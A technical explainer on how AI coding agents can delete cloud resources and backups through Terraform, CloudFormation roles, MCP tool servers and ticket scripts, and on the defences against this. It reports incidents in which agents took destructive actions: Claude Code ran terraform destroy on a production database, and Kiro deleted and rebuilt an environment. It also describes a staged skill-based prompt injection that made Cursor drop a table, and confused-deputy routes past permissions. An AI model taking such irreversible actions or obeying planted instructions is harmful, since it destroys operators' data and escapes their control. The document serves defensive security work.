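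As administrators, they copied files out of the company's storage and terminated production servers and databases. They also decrypted application keys and made the company's internal repositories public. The company detected the intrusion three days after the first compromise and removed the attackers' access. Google classes the damage as data destruction but doesn't mention backups. The attackers could have deleted the databases' automated backups too, unless the company had blocked administrators from deleting them.

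The GitHub accounts stolen in this attack had no AWS permissions of their own. GitHub issues identity tokens only to jobs, so the attackers had to use a job as a confused deputy to obtain the role's credentials. They then used those credentials directly, as the PocketOS agent did with its token.

An agent is unlikely to repeat all these steps by mistake. But the attackers started with a developer's access to GitHub, which companies routinely give to coding agents, and someone who can steer such an agent doesn't have to steal a token first. Google recommends GitHub tokens that expire soon and cover only specific repositories, and deployment roles that have no standing permission to create other roles. Google judges that the restriction on roles would have significantly delayed the attackers or stopped them.

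### Narrowing what a run can obtain

The first repair is to narrow Larkfield's trust policy, which could require all of the following: the infrastructure repository, the main branch, the production environment and the reviewed workflow. If the agent has its own GitHub account, the policy could also reject runs that the agent started, while still letting it start tests. This gives AWS a little of the information about a request's origin that Gallo found necessary. But it covers only one step, so if the agent writes a change and an engineer merges it, the run that follows is in the engineer's name.

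A workflow on any branch can specify the production environment, and the subject of its token will then contain `production` but no branch. A team that replaces a branch condition with an environment condition may therefore weaken its policy without noticing. GitHub and AWS both recommend protection rules, which can restrict the branches and tags that may deploy to each environment. Such a rule can stop a job on the agent's own branch from deploying to production, and it makes the environment name in a token good evidence that the code came from an allowed branch or tag.

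Testing and deploying should also use separate roles. Tests have to run on unreviewed code, so the testing role should reach only test resources. Larkfield could then let its agent start and even rewrite the test workflow. The separation works only if the roles' trust policies also differ. A workflow names its role in its file, so if the deployment role accepts every job in the repository, an agent can get that role by changing the name in the test workflow.

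None of these repairs has any effect when an authorized agent runs the approved workflow on the main branch. If the agent enters the wrong database name, the token still meets every condition and AWS issues the credentials. The damage then depends on whether the workflow checks the name and on what the deployment role is allowed to delete. For an infrastructure-as-code tool, that can include everything the tool manages.

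## Infrastructure-as-code deployments

When an engineer removes a resource from the configuration files, an infrastructure-as-code tool deletes it with the deployment role's permissions. An agent that can change those files, or the records the tool compares them with, may therefore be able to delete resources that its own account can't.

### Configuration and state

Engineers write a Terraform configuration that sets out the desired state of a company's systems, and Terraform keeps a state file that lists the real resources it manages. HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State* explains that Terraform needs this file to match names in the configuration to real resources. For example, a configuration might call a server `foo` while AWS identifies it as `i-abcd1234`. Early prototypes used cloud tags for this matching, but some resources don't support tags.

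Let C be the set of resources in the configuration and S the set in the state file. HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference* describes what happens when someone applies the configuration:

| Where the resource appears | What Terraform does |
|---|---|
| In C but not in S | Creates it |
| In S but not in C | Destroys it |
| In both, with changed settings | Updates it, or destroys and re-creates it if the cloud provider can't change that setting in place |

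If an engineer deletes the lines that define a database from the Terraform configuration, Terraform destroys the database because it is still recorded in Terraform's state. Renaming the block can have the same effect, because Terraform treats the new name as a new resource unless someone declares that the old one has moved. Changing a setting can also make Terraform destroy the database and create a new one, which starts out empty unless the configuration restores it from a snapshot.

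HashiCorp's *Resource Blocks* explains that an engineer who wants Terraform to stop managing a database without deleting it must replace the lines that define it with a `removed` block containing `destroy = false`, rather than just delete them.

What Terraform does depends as much on the state file as on the configuration. If the state file is empty, Terraform tries to create everything in C and destroys nothing. `terraform destroy` deletes everything in S, whatever the configuration contains. Someone who swaps one state file for another can therefore change what a later `terraform destroy` deletes without editing the configuration. By default, Terraform keeps the state in a local file. HashiCorp's *State* recommends shared remote storage instead, partly because people lose local files.

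### Plan and apply

According to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*, the apply command normally shows a new plan, which is a list of proposed changes, and waits for a person to approve it. The `-auto-approve` option skips the approval step. Terraform also skips it when applying a previously saved plan, even one that includes deletions, because the saved file counts as approval.

Nobody is at the keyboard of a build runner, so automated deployments use one of these two methods. HashiCorp's hosted service can start a plan and apply whenever new commits reach a chosen branch. HashiCorp says the service waits for confirmation, but a team can turn this off. If Larkfield's workflow applies changes with `-auto-approve`, a person's last chance to stop a deletion is before the change reaches the main branch. If the agent can also merge changes, nobody has that chance.

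### How the deployment role gains its permissions

A deployment role's permissions usually grow over time. When a team adds a new kind of resource to the files, the deployment fails until somebody gives the role another permission. That permission tends to stay after the team stops using the resource, because an unused permission doesn't make deployments fail.

Applications also need their own roles, and the deployment role often creates them. AWS warns that an identity can escalate its own permissions if it can create a role and attach any policy to it. The attackers who entered AWS through a company's GitHub workflows did this to become administrators.

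AWS has another way for an identity to use permissions it doesn't hold. Many AWS services need a role to do their work, and the permission `iam:PassRole` lets a user give them one. In an example from AWS, Alice isn't allowed to perform any action on the storage service S3. If she can pass a suitable role to a service that works with S3, that service can perform those actions for her.

According to AWS's *How to use the PassRole permission with IAM roles*, a user can pass a role to a service only if the user has permission to pass that role, the role's trust policy names the service, and the user and role are in the same account. AWS's activity log has no entry for passing a role, because `iam:PassRole` is a permission, not a request. An investigator has to find the role's name in the request that created or changed the resource.

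CloudFormation, Amazon's infrastructure-as-code service, manages resources in groups called stacks. Datadog's *Role with privilege escalation by actions 'cloudformation:CreateStack' and 'iam:PassRole'* warns that an identity with both permissions, and no limit on which roles it may pass, can use any role in the account. AWS restricts this to roles that trust CloudFormation, but these are the deployment roles, which are often among the most powerful in the account.

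An agent may not need permission to pass a role. According to AWS's *CloudFormation service role*, once someone has attached a role to a stack, CloudFormation uses it for every later operation on that stack. Anyone with permission to operate on the stack can therefore use the role through CloudFormation, even without `iam:PassRole`. Nobody can detach the role, although an update can replace it with another.

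Suppose Larkfield's agent could update a stack that included the database backup plan. If the agent submitted a new template without the plan, CloudFormation would delete the plan under the service role. The agent's permission list would include neither permission to delete the plan nor permission to pass roles. This would satisfy Gallo's four clauses, and CloudFormation would be a confused deputy unless the platform team meant the agent to remove backup plans.

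AWS recommends restricting which service roles a user may pass. This controls who can attach a strong role to a stack, but not who can update a stack that already has one, so a company has to restrict stack updates as well. AWS's *Configuring least-privilege permissions to use CloudFormation* describes stack policies, which can block updates to chosen resources.

AWS's *Forward access sessions (FAS) requests and permission evaluation* describes a condition, `aws:ViaAWSService`, that is true when CloudFormation makes the request, whether or not the stack has its own role. A company could use it to deny certain deletions through CloudFormation, although a few resource types don't follow the usual pattern. The condition doesn't identify who prompted the request, so it would block an administrator's legitimate change as well as the agent's.

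Terraform has no equivalent of a service role. It uses whatever credentials are available on the machine where it runs, which at Larkfield are those of the deployment role. Terraform files can also contain commands for that machine to execute, and the plan doesn't show what those commands will do. An agent that can get its own edits applied can therefore do almost anything the deployment role can, without holding the role itself.

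### Backups in the same files as production

Larkfield's platform team manages databases and their backups with the same files so that every new database gets a backup schedule. This also lets one edit remove both. If the agent deletes a folder it thinks is an abandoned project, the next run may delete the database, remove it from the backup plan and schedule the deletion of its encryption key.

Removing the database's lines from the Terraform files may be enough to delete some backups. GitLab's *Turn off delete_automated_backups on RDS instances*, a request from engineers who run GitLab's hosted product, points out that by default Terraform deletes an RDS database's automated backups when it deletes the database. The engineers wanted the opposite default so that they could restore a database Terraform had deleted by accident. If nobody has overridden the default, the setting won't appear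 in the files a reviewer reads.

The vault is harder to remove because AWS does not delete a vault that still contains copies. But an edit that shortens how long new copies are kept looks like any other configuration change.

### The DataTalks.Club deletion

DataTalks.Club runs free courses in data engineering and machine learning. Late on February 26, 2026, its founder, Alexey Grigorev, lost the production database behind its course platform. He gives a timeline in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* and added details in an interview for Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

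Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a second website to AWS. The agent advised him to create a separate Terraform project. He chose to add the site to the existing project so that the two could share a private network, which he thought might save $5 to $10 a month. The deletion then happened in five steps:

1. Grigorev had changed computers and wrongly assumed that the Terraform state was in shared storage. It was still on the old machine. With an empty state, Terraform planned to create about a hundred resources, when he expected five or six.
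2. The agent was running in a mode that skips requests for permission, so it was already applying the plan while he was trying to understand the number. He stopped it, but Terraform had created some duplicates.
3. He told the agent to identify the duplicates with AWS's command-line tool and delete only those.
4. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer as an archive and pointed the agent to it. The agent unpacked the archive, and the production state file replaced the current one. Grigorev didn't notice.
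5. When some duplicates proved hard to delete, the agent proposed `terraform destroy` as a simpler method. Grigorev agreed, and Terraform deleted everything listed in the production state, including the database, the network and the load balancers.

The database held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Grigorev expected to restore it from the snapshot AWS had made at 2 a.m. The event log showed that the snapshot had existed, but he couldn't open it. AWS Support confirmed that the deletion request had covered the snapshots too.

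Support then found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see in his account and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. One table in the copy had 1,943,200 rows. He had upgraded his support plan that night for a faster response, which added about 10% to his AWS bill. Other customers can't count on the same result, since AWS's *DeleteDBInstance* describes such backups as unrecoverable.

Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, traces the loss to a setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates but not why production was deleted. If the agent had run the destroy command before unpacking the archive, Terraform would have deleted only the resources it had just created.

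Terraform and the agent both used Grigorev's own AWS access, so the agent could have deleted the production database directly. Terraform was not a confused deputy, because it had no permission that the agent lacked. The agent was not a confused deputy acting for Grigorev either, because he was allowed to delete everything he owned.

The case still resembles Hardy's compiler in that the names of the targets and the permission to act on them came from different sources. Neither Grigorev nor the agent named the production database when the agent ran the destroy command. The command took its targets from an old state file and used Grigorev's credentials to delete them. It would have failed if those credentials had covered only the new website.

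With a small change to the setup, the runner would become a true confused deputy. Suppose an agent with no cloud access could overwrite the state file in Larkfield's shared storage and start a job that runs `terraform destroy`. The runner would use its own permissions to delete the targets the agent chose. A reviewer listing the ways to influence a deployment should therefore include write access to the state file, even though it looks like permission to edit an ordinary document.

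Grigorev accepted responsibility, then moved the Terraform state to shared storage and gave the new website its own Terraform project. The agent no longer runs Terraform, so he reads each plan and runs the commands himself. He also turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, and he now makes backups that Terraform doesn't manage.

He also tests his backups every night. A script creates a new database from the latest automated backup, runs a simple query on it, and stops it so that he pays only for storage. The script then deletes the copy from the night before. This is a good way to test backups, but the script needs permission to delete a database. If an agent could choose which database the script deletes, it could use the script to delete one that it has no permission to delete directly.

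### The Kiro outage

Another case involved Amazon's coding agent, Kiro. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter. In mid-December 2025, engineers let Kiro make changes to a system that AWS customers use, and it chose to delete and rebuild the environment, causing a 13-hour interruption. The agent had the same permissions as the engineer operating it, and no second person had to approve the change.

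Amazon disputes that account and blames a misconfigured role, which it calls a user error that could have happened with any tool. It says the interruption was brief and affected only Cost Explorer in one of its 39 regions, with no effect on storage or databases. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

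Both explanations can be true, because an agent can make a bad choice while holding a role too broad to limit the damage. In both accounts, the agent used its operator's access directly, so no deputy was involved. Neither account mentions lost backups. Amazon has since required peer review for production access, which addresses the missing second approval in the press account.

### Approving a file while its dependencies change

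Requiring a second person to approve a deployment works only if the approval covers what the deployment will do. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (Hossen, 2026) examines approvals that cover a single file. Larkfield's deployment workflow may contain little more than an instruction to run Terraform, while the Terraform files determine what the deployment deletes. If someone changes a Terraform file after a reviewer approves the workflow, a later check will still show that the workflow is unchanged.

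Hossen measured how often this situation arises in 20 public code repositories. Of 5,251 commits, 542 changed at least one file that the approved task would read. In 296 of those (54.6%), the approved file itself stayed the same. These were ordinary changes, not attacks. The 95% interval for that share is wide, from 35.6% to 70.6%, and one repository that deploys with Terraform accounts for 130 of the 296 commits. Hossen chose repositories whose workflows depend on other files, so the figure doesn't describe GitHub as a whole.

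The proposed defence is to approve the task's authority set, A(R, t), which contains every file in repository R that task t is configured to read. The approval stores a digest, or short fingerprint, of the contents of a set of files F. Before the task runs, a checker recalculates the digest and blocks the task if it has changed. The approval is sound, or has what Hossen calls authority-set integrity, if F contains all of A(R, t). It is exact if F contains all of A(R, t) and nothing else.

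For an approval meant to stay valid while the code changes, the choices compare as follows:

| What the approval covers | Commits that require a new approval | Relevant commits it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The text of a command | 0 | 542 |
| The workflow file | 246 | 296 |
| The authority set | 542 | 0 |
| The whole repository at one commit | 5,251 | 0 |

Approving one exact commit is the simplest secure method for a single deployment, and Hossen recommends it wherever a run can be tied to a commit. It doesn't work for standing permission, such as a rule that lets an agent run a certain deployment command for several weeks. Approving the authority set would interrupt people on about one commit in ten.

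Hossen tested the defence on a local copy of a public project by editing one of its Terraform files to add permission to write to a storage bucket. A check on the workflow file accepted the change, but a check on all 44 files in the authority set rejected it. An edit that removed a database's backup plan would also change the digest.

Identifying the files is the difficult part. Hossen asked two coding agents to do it, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Across four tasks, they included every necessary file in 59 of 62 valid runs. But on the Terraform task, two of Claude Code's eight runs covered five workflow files and no Terraform files. Those two records looked as valid as the rest because their digests were correct for the files they covered.

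Hossen therefore recommends that the checker calculate the digest itself and get the list from something it can verify, such as a reviewed list in the repository, a rule that includes whole directories, or the tool's own record of its inputs. For example, a saved Terraform plan contains the configuration Terraform used to make it.

The authority-set integrity check covers only files in the repository. Teams should keep Terraform's state file elsewhere because it can contain secrets, so the check would have missed the replaced state file at DataTalks.Club. Approving a saved plan protects better against this, because the plan lists the actual deletions and Terraform won't apply it if the state has changed since the plan was made.

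### Deletion protection, plan review and separate backups

Terraform's `prevent_destroy` setting makes it reject any plan that would destroy a chosen resource. HashiCorp recommends it for databases and other resources that are costly to replace. It blocks the destroy command and accidental replacements, and would probably have saved the DataTalks.Club database. But the setting is part of the code that defines the resource, so if an agent deletes that code, the protection is deleted too and Terraform destroys the resource.

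nurhun, in *Prevent_destroy with apply*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, asked how to close this gap. The reply was that only a rule in an outside system can reliably prevent the deletion. RDS deletion protection is one such rule. AWS's *Amazon RDS Now Provides Database Deletion Protection* (2018) explains that it applies to requests from programs as well as the web console, so Terraform can't bypass it by deleting the lines.

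The deployment role can usually turn this protection off, however, so an agent could disable it in one change and remove the database in another. The extra step helps against careless edits and gives a reviewer something to notice, but it doesn't help much if the agent sees a deletion protection error and treats it as another obstacle to fix.

Reading the plan is the most direct check, since a plan for the DataTalks.Club command would have listed the production database among the resources to destroy. Grigorev's timeline attributes the deletion to an auto-approved command, so Terraform did not prompt for confirmation. A deployment pipeline should save the plan, have a person approve it, and then apply that same file. The agent must not be able to start the final step on its own, because Terraform applies a saved plan without a confirmation prompt.

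People may still miss a deletion in a long plan. The plan may also list a database for destruction without making clear that its automated backups will be deleted too. Some evidence suggests that people don't always review changes closely. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-checking software. Although 96% of respondents didn't trust AI-generated code to be correct, only 48% always checked it before committing it. An Amazon engineer told Nolan that some colleagues had stopped reviewing code altogether. Neither source covers infrastructure plans. A pipeline could reduce the amount of review by approving routine changes automatically and asking a person only when a plan destroys a resource or alters a backup setting.

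Keeping backups outside the managed state protects them from a different mistake, running a destroy command, because Terraform doesn't plan to delete resources that are absent from its state. Larkfield could move its vault out of the production files with a `removed` block. It would have to check the plan carefully, because deleting the lines without that block would make Terraform destroy the vault.

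Leaving the vault out of the state doesn't remove the deployment role's access to it, so at Larkfield a change to a configuration file could still delete the vault's copies through that role. Grigorev's new backups have a similar weakness. He exports them to S3 and keeps earlier versions of each file, but in the same AWS account as production, so an identity with enough permissions there could delete the earlier versions too. He told Rootly that a larger team should use separate accounts for development and production, but that he didn't want the extra work for a project he runs alone.

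If Larkfield's platform team stops creating databases and backup schedules together, somebody may add a database and forget to back it up. The team could still define both in code, but in two separate projects, each with its own state file and deployment role. The production project would have no access to the vault, and Larkfield's agent would be unable to start or edit the backup project.

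## Tool servers and ticketing integrations

Separate projects would stop Larkfield's agent from deleting vault copies through the deployment workflow, but the agent can also call the database tool server and open tickets. In both cases, software or a person with more permissions than the agent carries out its requests. The agent's reach depends on whose credentials that software or person uses and on whether anything checks the details of each request.

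### Whose credentials a tool server uses

A tool server has to authenticate to the system behind it, such as a database. It can log in with one service credential for all its callers, pass along the token it received from the caller, or obtain a new token issued for that caller and that system.

If a tool server connects to the database with a shared service account, every caller, including the agent, can do anything that the server's tools support and the account permits, even if the caller's own database permissions don't allow it. If the server instead uses a token that represents the caller, the caller can do only what the tools support and its own permissions allow.

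| How the server authenticates | The agent's reach through it | What the database's log shows |
|---|---|---|
| One shared service credential | T ∩ A, the same for every caller | The service account, whoever called |
| The caller's token, passed along unchanged | T ∩ C, but the token may also work elsewhere | The caller, often with no sign of the server |
| A new token for that caller and that database | T ∩ C | The caller, and the server too if the token names both |

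The shared credential is the easiest to set up, and Larkfield's database server uses one. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) points out that the database receives only the server's identity, not which agent called or why. If three agents use the server and a table disappears, the database's log shows the same account name whichever agent was responsible. The server's own log can identify the agent only if the server authenticated its callers and recorded them.

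Passing the caller's token along removes the extra reach, because the server adds no permissions of its own. But the token then has to work at more than one service, and Thakker warns in the Help Net Security interview that it could be stolen at any service along the way. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* adds that callers could take such a token straight to the database, skipping any rate limits or request checks on the server. Investigators would also have trouble tracing a request if the database's log didn't show which server had forwarded it.

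A new token works only at the database, which applies the caller's permissions. Larkfield's agent has no permissions there, so the database team would have to grant it some. This takes work, but it puts the agent's database access back on the agent's own permission list, where a reviewer can find it.

The new token helps less when the caller is a person with broad access. If a database administrator asks an agent to tidy one table, a token with all the administrator's permissions lets the agent drop any table. Surapani and colleagues describe a similar failure in which every credential is valid. A user asks an agent to summarise invoices, and one message contains an instruction to make a payment. The agent passes this instruction to a finance agent without mentioning that the task was read-only. The payment service can authenticate the finance agent, but it can't detect that the request exceeds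 what the user asked for. It could do so only if every system passed along the user's original limits with the request.

### The MCP rules

The current MCP specification is version 2026-07-28. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires a client to name the server it wants a token for, and requires that server to check that each token it receives was issued for it. Servers must not "accept or transit any other tokens". Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a server that calls another system to use a separate token from that system's own authorization service.

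These rules prohibit token passthrough, but they don't require the separate token to represent the caller. Larkfield's server could follow them and still use one powerful service account for every caller. Authorization is also optional in MCP. Servers that run on the user's computer and communicate directly with the client program are supposed to take their credentials from their environment instead. If the agent has a command line on that computer, it may be able to read those credentials and use them without the server. The agent would then be using a found credential, as with the PocketOS token, rather than exploiting a confused deputy.

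The specification has its own confused-deputy case, which involves a proxy server that connects many MCP clients to one outside service. The outside service knows the proxy by a single fixed ID, while the proxy lets new clients register themselves. Model Context Protocol's security guide describes the attack in roughly these steps:

1. An employee connects to the outside service through the proxy and agrees to give it access. The service leaves a cookie in the employee's browser that records consent for the proxy's ID.
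2. An attacker registers a new client with the proxy and gives a return address that the attacker controls.
3. The attacker sends the employee a link that requests access for this client.
4. When the employee clicks, the outside service finds the cookie and skips the consent screen.
5. The proxy sends an authorization code to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges it for a token and can then use the service as the employee.

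The proxy is the deputy, and its shared ID let one client benefit from consent the employee had given for another. To prevent this, the proxy must record which clients each user has approved and ask the user before it forwards a request from a new one. Its consent page must show the client's name, the access it wants and the address that will receive the token. The July version also deprecated the self-registration that the attack relies on, although self-registration still works for now, according to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

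This attack requires an outsider and a person who clicks a link. An approved agent can ask the server to drop the wrong table without either, so a proxy could implement all of these protections and still carry out the request.

Many MCP servers don't check who is calling. Huang and colleagues analysed 6,137 of them with a tool that finds where each call starts a sensitive operation and whether the code checks authorization first. For some servers, they also ran calls to see whether an earlier authorization still applied. In 2,846 servers (46.4%), authorization was missing, or the server stored it and reused it for later calls. The share was 52% among servers for developers. In a separate look at 87 MCP projects with more than a thousand GitHub stars, they found eight with flaws that could let an attacker run commands on the server.

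When a tool server stores authorization, an agent's access can depend on who used the server earlier. Suppose a Larkfield administrator signs in to a tool server in the morning and the server keeps the authorization. An agent that calls the server in the afternoon can use the administrator's access, though nobody has changed a permission. A reviewer who tested the agent before the administrator signed in would have seen its calls fail.

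The 46.4% isn't an estimate of how many companies are exposed. Telling callers apart matters little when only one agent on one computer can contact the server, and Huang and colleagues didn't measure how many of the servers could delete backups.

### Allowing a tool and checking a call

A developer can limit the kinds of action an agent can take by choosing its tools, but this doesn't limit what the agent uses them on. Suppose Larkfield's database team copies a table within the same database before changing its structure, so that it can undo a mistake in minutes. Imports also leave temporary tables behind, and the tool server offers `drop_table` so that the agent can remove them. One evening the agent misreads a list and calls `drop_table` on `orders_backup_1204`, a copy the team made that afternoon.

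| Check | What it looks at | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's list of tools | Whether it includes `drop_table` | Allowed |
| The tool's input format | Whether the table name is text | Allowed |
| The database's permissions | Whether the server's account may drop this table | Allowed |
| A check on the call's values | Whether the agent may have this table dropped | Refused |

Only the last check compares the named target with what the agent was entitled to do. Without it, the server is a confused deputy.

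The July version of MCP requires requests over HTTP to carry the tool's name in a header, so a gateway between agents and servers can allow or block a call without reading its body. If the tool drops database tables, the name of the table is in the body. A gateway that reads only headers therefore couldn't distinguish a call to drop a temporary table from a call to drop the backup copy.

Tools can carry labels, such as `destructiveHint`, that describe their risks. AuthZed's *MCP authorization patterns* explains that these labels are meant to make the client program prompt a person for approval, but that they don't enforce anything. A compromised agent may be able to skip that prompt and send the call directly.

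With the July version, a server can also pause a call to ask the user a question. The server replies that it needs more input, and the client resends the original call with the answer attached. In Model Context Protocol's announcement, Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase gives the example of a query that would delete data. The server still depends on the client to ask a person rather than let the agent answer. The server should also check that the repeated call has the same table name the person approved.

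The Model Context Protocol (MCP) no longer has sessions, so a server that needs to remember a task gives the agent a handle, such as a job number, to include in later calls. The MCP specification says servers must not treat possession of a handle as proof of identity. They should store each handle with the user it belongs to and reject it from anyone else. Otherwise, an agent that found another agent's job number in a log could continue that agent's maintenance job.

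### The framework audit

LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit handle calls in different ways, but Mellafe Zuvic found that none of them checks values by default. Developers who build on common agent software like this have to add the check themselves.

LangChain finds the tool by name, usually checks the format of the input, and runs it. Developers can attach code that observes each call, but they can't rely on it to stop one. They can also require human approval, which is off by default. LlamaIndex checks that the tool exists and then runs it with the values the model supplied. If the tool doesn't exist, LlamaIndex reports this to the model but doesn't treat the attempt as a security event. Stripe's toolkit limits the available actions and works within the permissions of a restricted key, but it forwards the model's values for the amount, the customer and other details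 unchanged.

Mellafe Zuvic doesn't describe these as vulnerabilities. The frameworks leave the check to the developer by design, and an application whose developer adds one does not have this gap. The audit covered only public code, so Stripe's hosted MCP service may perform additional checks.

Mellafe Zuvic also built a control called ScopeGate, which sits between the model and its tools. It blocks calls to tools that its policy doesn't list and calls with values outside the allowed set. For payments, it checks that the amount is a real number between zero and a ceiling. Some actions also need a key that prevents the same request from running twice, which would help against an agent stuck in a retry loop. ScopeGate blocks a call if any check fails or causes an error, and it doesn't use a language model to decide.

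People must write the policy on which tables the agent may drop, and the model must have no way to influence it. If the agent could add a table to the list, anyone who controlled the agent's instructions could add one too. A rule that allows any table whose name starts with `import_` would be easier to maintain than a list, but an agent with a tool for renaming tables could give another table that prefix and then drop it.

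ScopeGate allowed none of 48 prepared calls designed to get past it with tricks such as altered spelling, invisible characters and values of the wrong type. These tests had exposed a flaw in an earlier version, which accepted a special value meaning "not a number" as a payment amount because that value is never greater than the ceiling. Mellafe Zuvic then had a language model attack the gate for 40 rounds, giving it the reason for each refusal. The model made 29 unauthorised attempts, and ScopeGate refused them all. Of the other 11 calls, nine were malformed, and ScopeGate allowed the remaining two, which were harmless. In a simulated payment service, three models each attempted a forbidden payout in all ten trials, and ScopeGate blocked every one. It also allowed all ten legitimate calls.

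A percentage failure rate means less for ScopeGate than for a model, because ScopeGate applies fixed rules and will refuse the same call under the same policy every time. The remaining uncertainty is about tricks that nobody has tried. Mellafe Zuvic limits the results to those 48 calls, that attacker and 40 rounds, and lists longer attacks, timing tricks and attempts to corrupt the policy as future work. ScopeGate only limits what a model can do through the tools it covers, and doesn't stop the model from following malicious instructions.

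The tests involved payments, and a company would have to adapt the rules for databases. For example, ScopeGate's range for amounts starts at zero because a refund of zero is harmless. The same range for a backup retention period would let an agent set it to zero, which turns off an RDS database's automated backups and deletes the existing ones. The policy would need a minimum above zero as well as a maximum.

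Checking values also works only if the values are specific. If Larkfield's server had a general tool that runs any database command, the agent could use it to drop the copy or change the retention period that the nightly archive job reads. Checking such a command would require working out everything it might do. Narrow tools are much easier to check, and so is a database account that can drop only temporary tables.

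### Agents that write tickets

Some tickets start an automated runbook, a set of steps for a routine job such as retiring a server. Others go to a staff member, who does the work with their own access rights.

When an agent writes a ticket, it requests an action that another system carries out. If Larkfield's agent opens a "retire database" ticket and fills in a name, the ticket script retires that database under its own service account. The ticket's fields act like the values passed to a tool and need the same kind of check. The script should confirm that the agent is allowed to have that database retired, not only that the form is complete.

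The script can make this comparison only if it can tell that an agent filed the ticket. Companies may connect agents to the ticketing system through one integration account, or let each agent use the account of whoever started it. The ticket would then show the name of the integration or the employee, and the script wouldn't know to apply a rule about agents.

A member of staff can question or refuse a ticket, which a fixed script can't do. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) calls a system a copilot if it gives advice that a person judges and carries out. An agent whose tickets all go to people resembles a copilot if those people judge the tickets. Suppose the agent files a ticket to delete an old database and its backups because nothing has connected to the database for 90 days. An administrator confirms this on a graph and deletes everything, unaware that the finance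 team uses the database once a year. The administrator checked that the agent's reason was true, but not whether it justified deleting the backups.

In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of agents in network and IT operations, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) list fatigue, time pressure, misplaced trust and unclear ownership among the reasons human approval can fail. They recommend against repeated approval requests that contain little information, because people learn to approve them routinely. They found no study devoted mainly to how staff perform when they work alongside such agents for long periods, so nobody has good figures for how often a person would catch a bad ticket. A reviewer should keep these paths on the list and note that each one depends on a person.

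### Agents that read tickets

An agent that reads tickets can end up acting on behalf of whoever wrote them, even a customer with no account on Larkfield's systems. In their threat model, Bilal and colleagues treat tickets as untrusted inputs and actions in the ticketing system as privileged tools. They write that text from untrusted inputs can suggest what to investigate but must not lead to a change without an independent check.

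The risk is greater if the same agent also writes tickets. Suppose a customer's message contains a hidden request to retire a database, and the agent copies it into a new internal ticket of a type the customer could not have opened. The script receives the ticket from an internal account, in the correct format, with nothing to show that the request came from outside. If labels start automation, changing a label can have the same effect, so even an agent limited to sorting tickets may be able to give a request more authority than its author had.

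In the interview with Help Net Security, Thakker argues that an agent that has read untrusted content should take no consequential action until somebody approves it. At Larkfield this would cover any ticket the agent writes after reading a customer's message, at least for the ticket types that start a script. The simplest way to enforce this is to have one agent read customer messages and another open internal tickets. But if the first agent can send messages to the second, hidden instructions can still reach the second.

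### Separating proposals from changes

Bilal and colleagues recommend what they call a propose-commit split. The model may read evidence and draft a change, but a gate outside the model decides whether the change takes effect. In slightly simplified notation, the gate is:

g(a, E) = Π(a) ∧ I(x ⊕ a) ∧ Integrity(E)

Here a is the proposed action, E is the evidence the agent collected, and x is the current state of the system. Π(a) is true if the company's access and change policy allows the action. I(x ⊕ a) is true if the system would still satisfy fixed conditions, called invariants, after the action. Integrity(E) is true if the evidence comes from known sources and is consistent. The action goes ahead only if all three are true.

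The policy would specify whether this agent may request the retirement of a Larkfield database. The evidence check would determine whether the claim that nobody uses the database came from connection records or only from the text of a ticket.

Choosing the invariant is harder. "Every production database has a working backup" would allow a proposal that deletes a database together with its backups, because afterwards the database is no longer in production. An invariant that forbids deleting any copy before its retention period ends would block the proposal. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that a gate is only as good as its checks. It can also be wrong if the evidence is out of date or the system has changed in ways the gate doesn't model.

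They divide an agent's tools into those that read, those that propose and those that execute. Opening a ticket is a proposal if a person or a gate then decides whether to make the change. If a script fulfils the ticket as soon as it arrives, opening the ticket executes the change. Larkfield therefore can't classify "open tickets" from the permission's name. The classification may differ between ticket types, and it can change when the service desk automates a job that people used to do by hand.

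Bilal and colleagues want a reviewer to receive the exact change, its preconditions, the check results, and plans for applying the change in stages and for reversing it. Nobody can write a plan to reverse the deletion of a database's last copy once any soft-delete period has passed, so under their scheme an agent shouldn't have a tool that executes such a deletion, however good the other checks are.

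Thakker recommends a similar split for agents that change infrastructure. The agent may open a change and run the plan, but it needs a separate permission to apply the change, which must also go through the same review as a person's.

Bilal and colleagues propose the split, but it has had little direct testing so far. Of the 185 sources in their survey, only 28 evaluate a language model on operations work, and 13 of those test a complete operational system. Eight of the 13 systems only read and diagnose. The other five propose or make limited changes, and four of them were tested making those changes. None of the 13 studies tested the full sequence of proposal, independent check, execution and reversal. Only one of the 28 sources is mainly about security. Support for the split comes mostly from older work that didn't involve language models and looked at checking network changes before they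 take effect.

### A staged deletion from a Linear ticket

*We Asked an AI Agent to Close a Linear Ticket* (Migdal, 2026), which the industry group Cloud Security Alliance republished in August 2026, describes a test that the security company Eve Security staged. A developer asked the coding agent Cursor to implement a ticket from Linear, a project-tracking product. Cursor loaded a skill, a file of reusable instructions, for reading and closing tickets. The skill also contained an instruction to drop, or delete, a table called `insurance_claims`, and Cursor did so.

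The instruction to delete was in the skill, although the title suggests that the ticket caused the deletion. The agent already had access to the database through its own tools, so the ticketing system contributed no permissions. The agent was a deputy for whoever had written the skill. It would have been a requester if it had opened a ticket and a script had then dropped the table.

Migdal recommends treating skills and tool servers like any other outside software and reviewing them before an agent can load them. This is sensible, since a reviewer who checked only the ticket would have found nothing wrong. Migdal also recommends a security product that inspects each action between the agent and the database, which is the kind of product Eve Security sells. The post doesn't report how many times Eve Security ran the test or whether the table had a backup, so it shows that this sequence is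 possible but not how likely it is.
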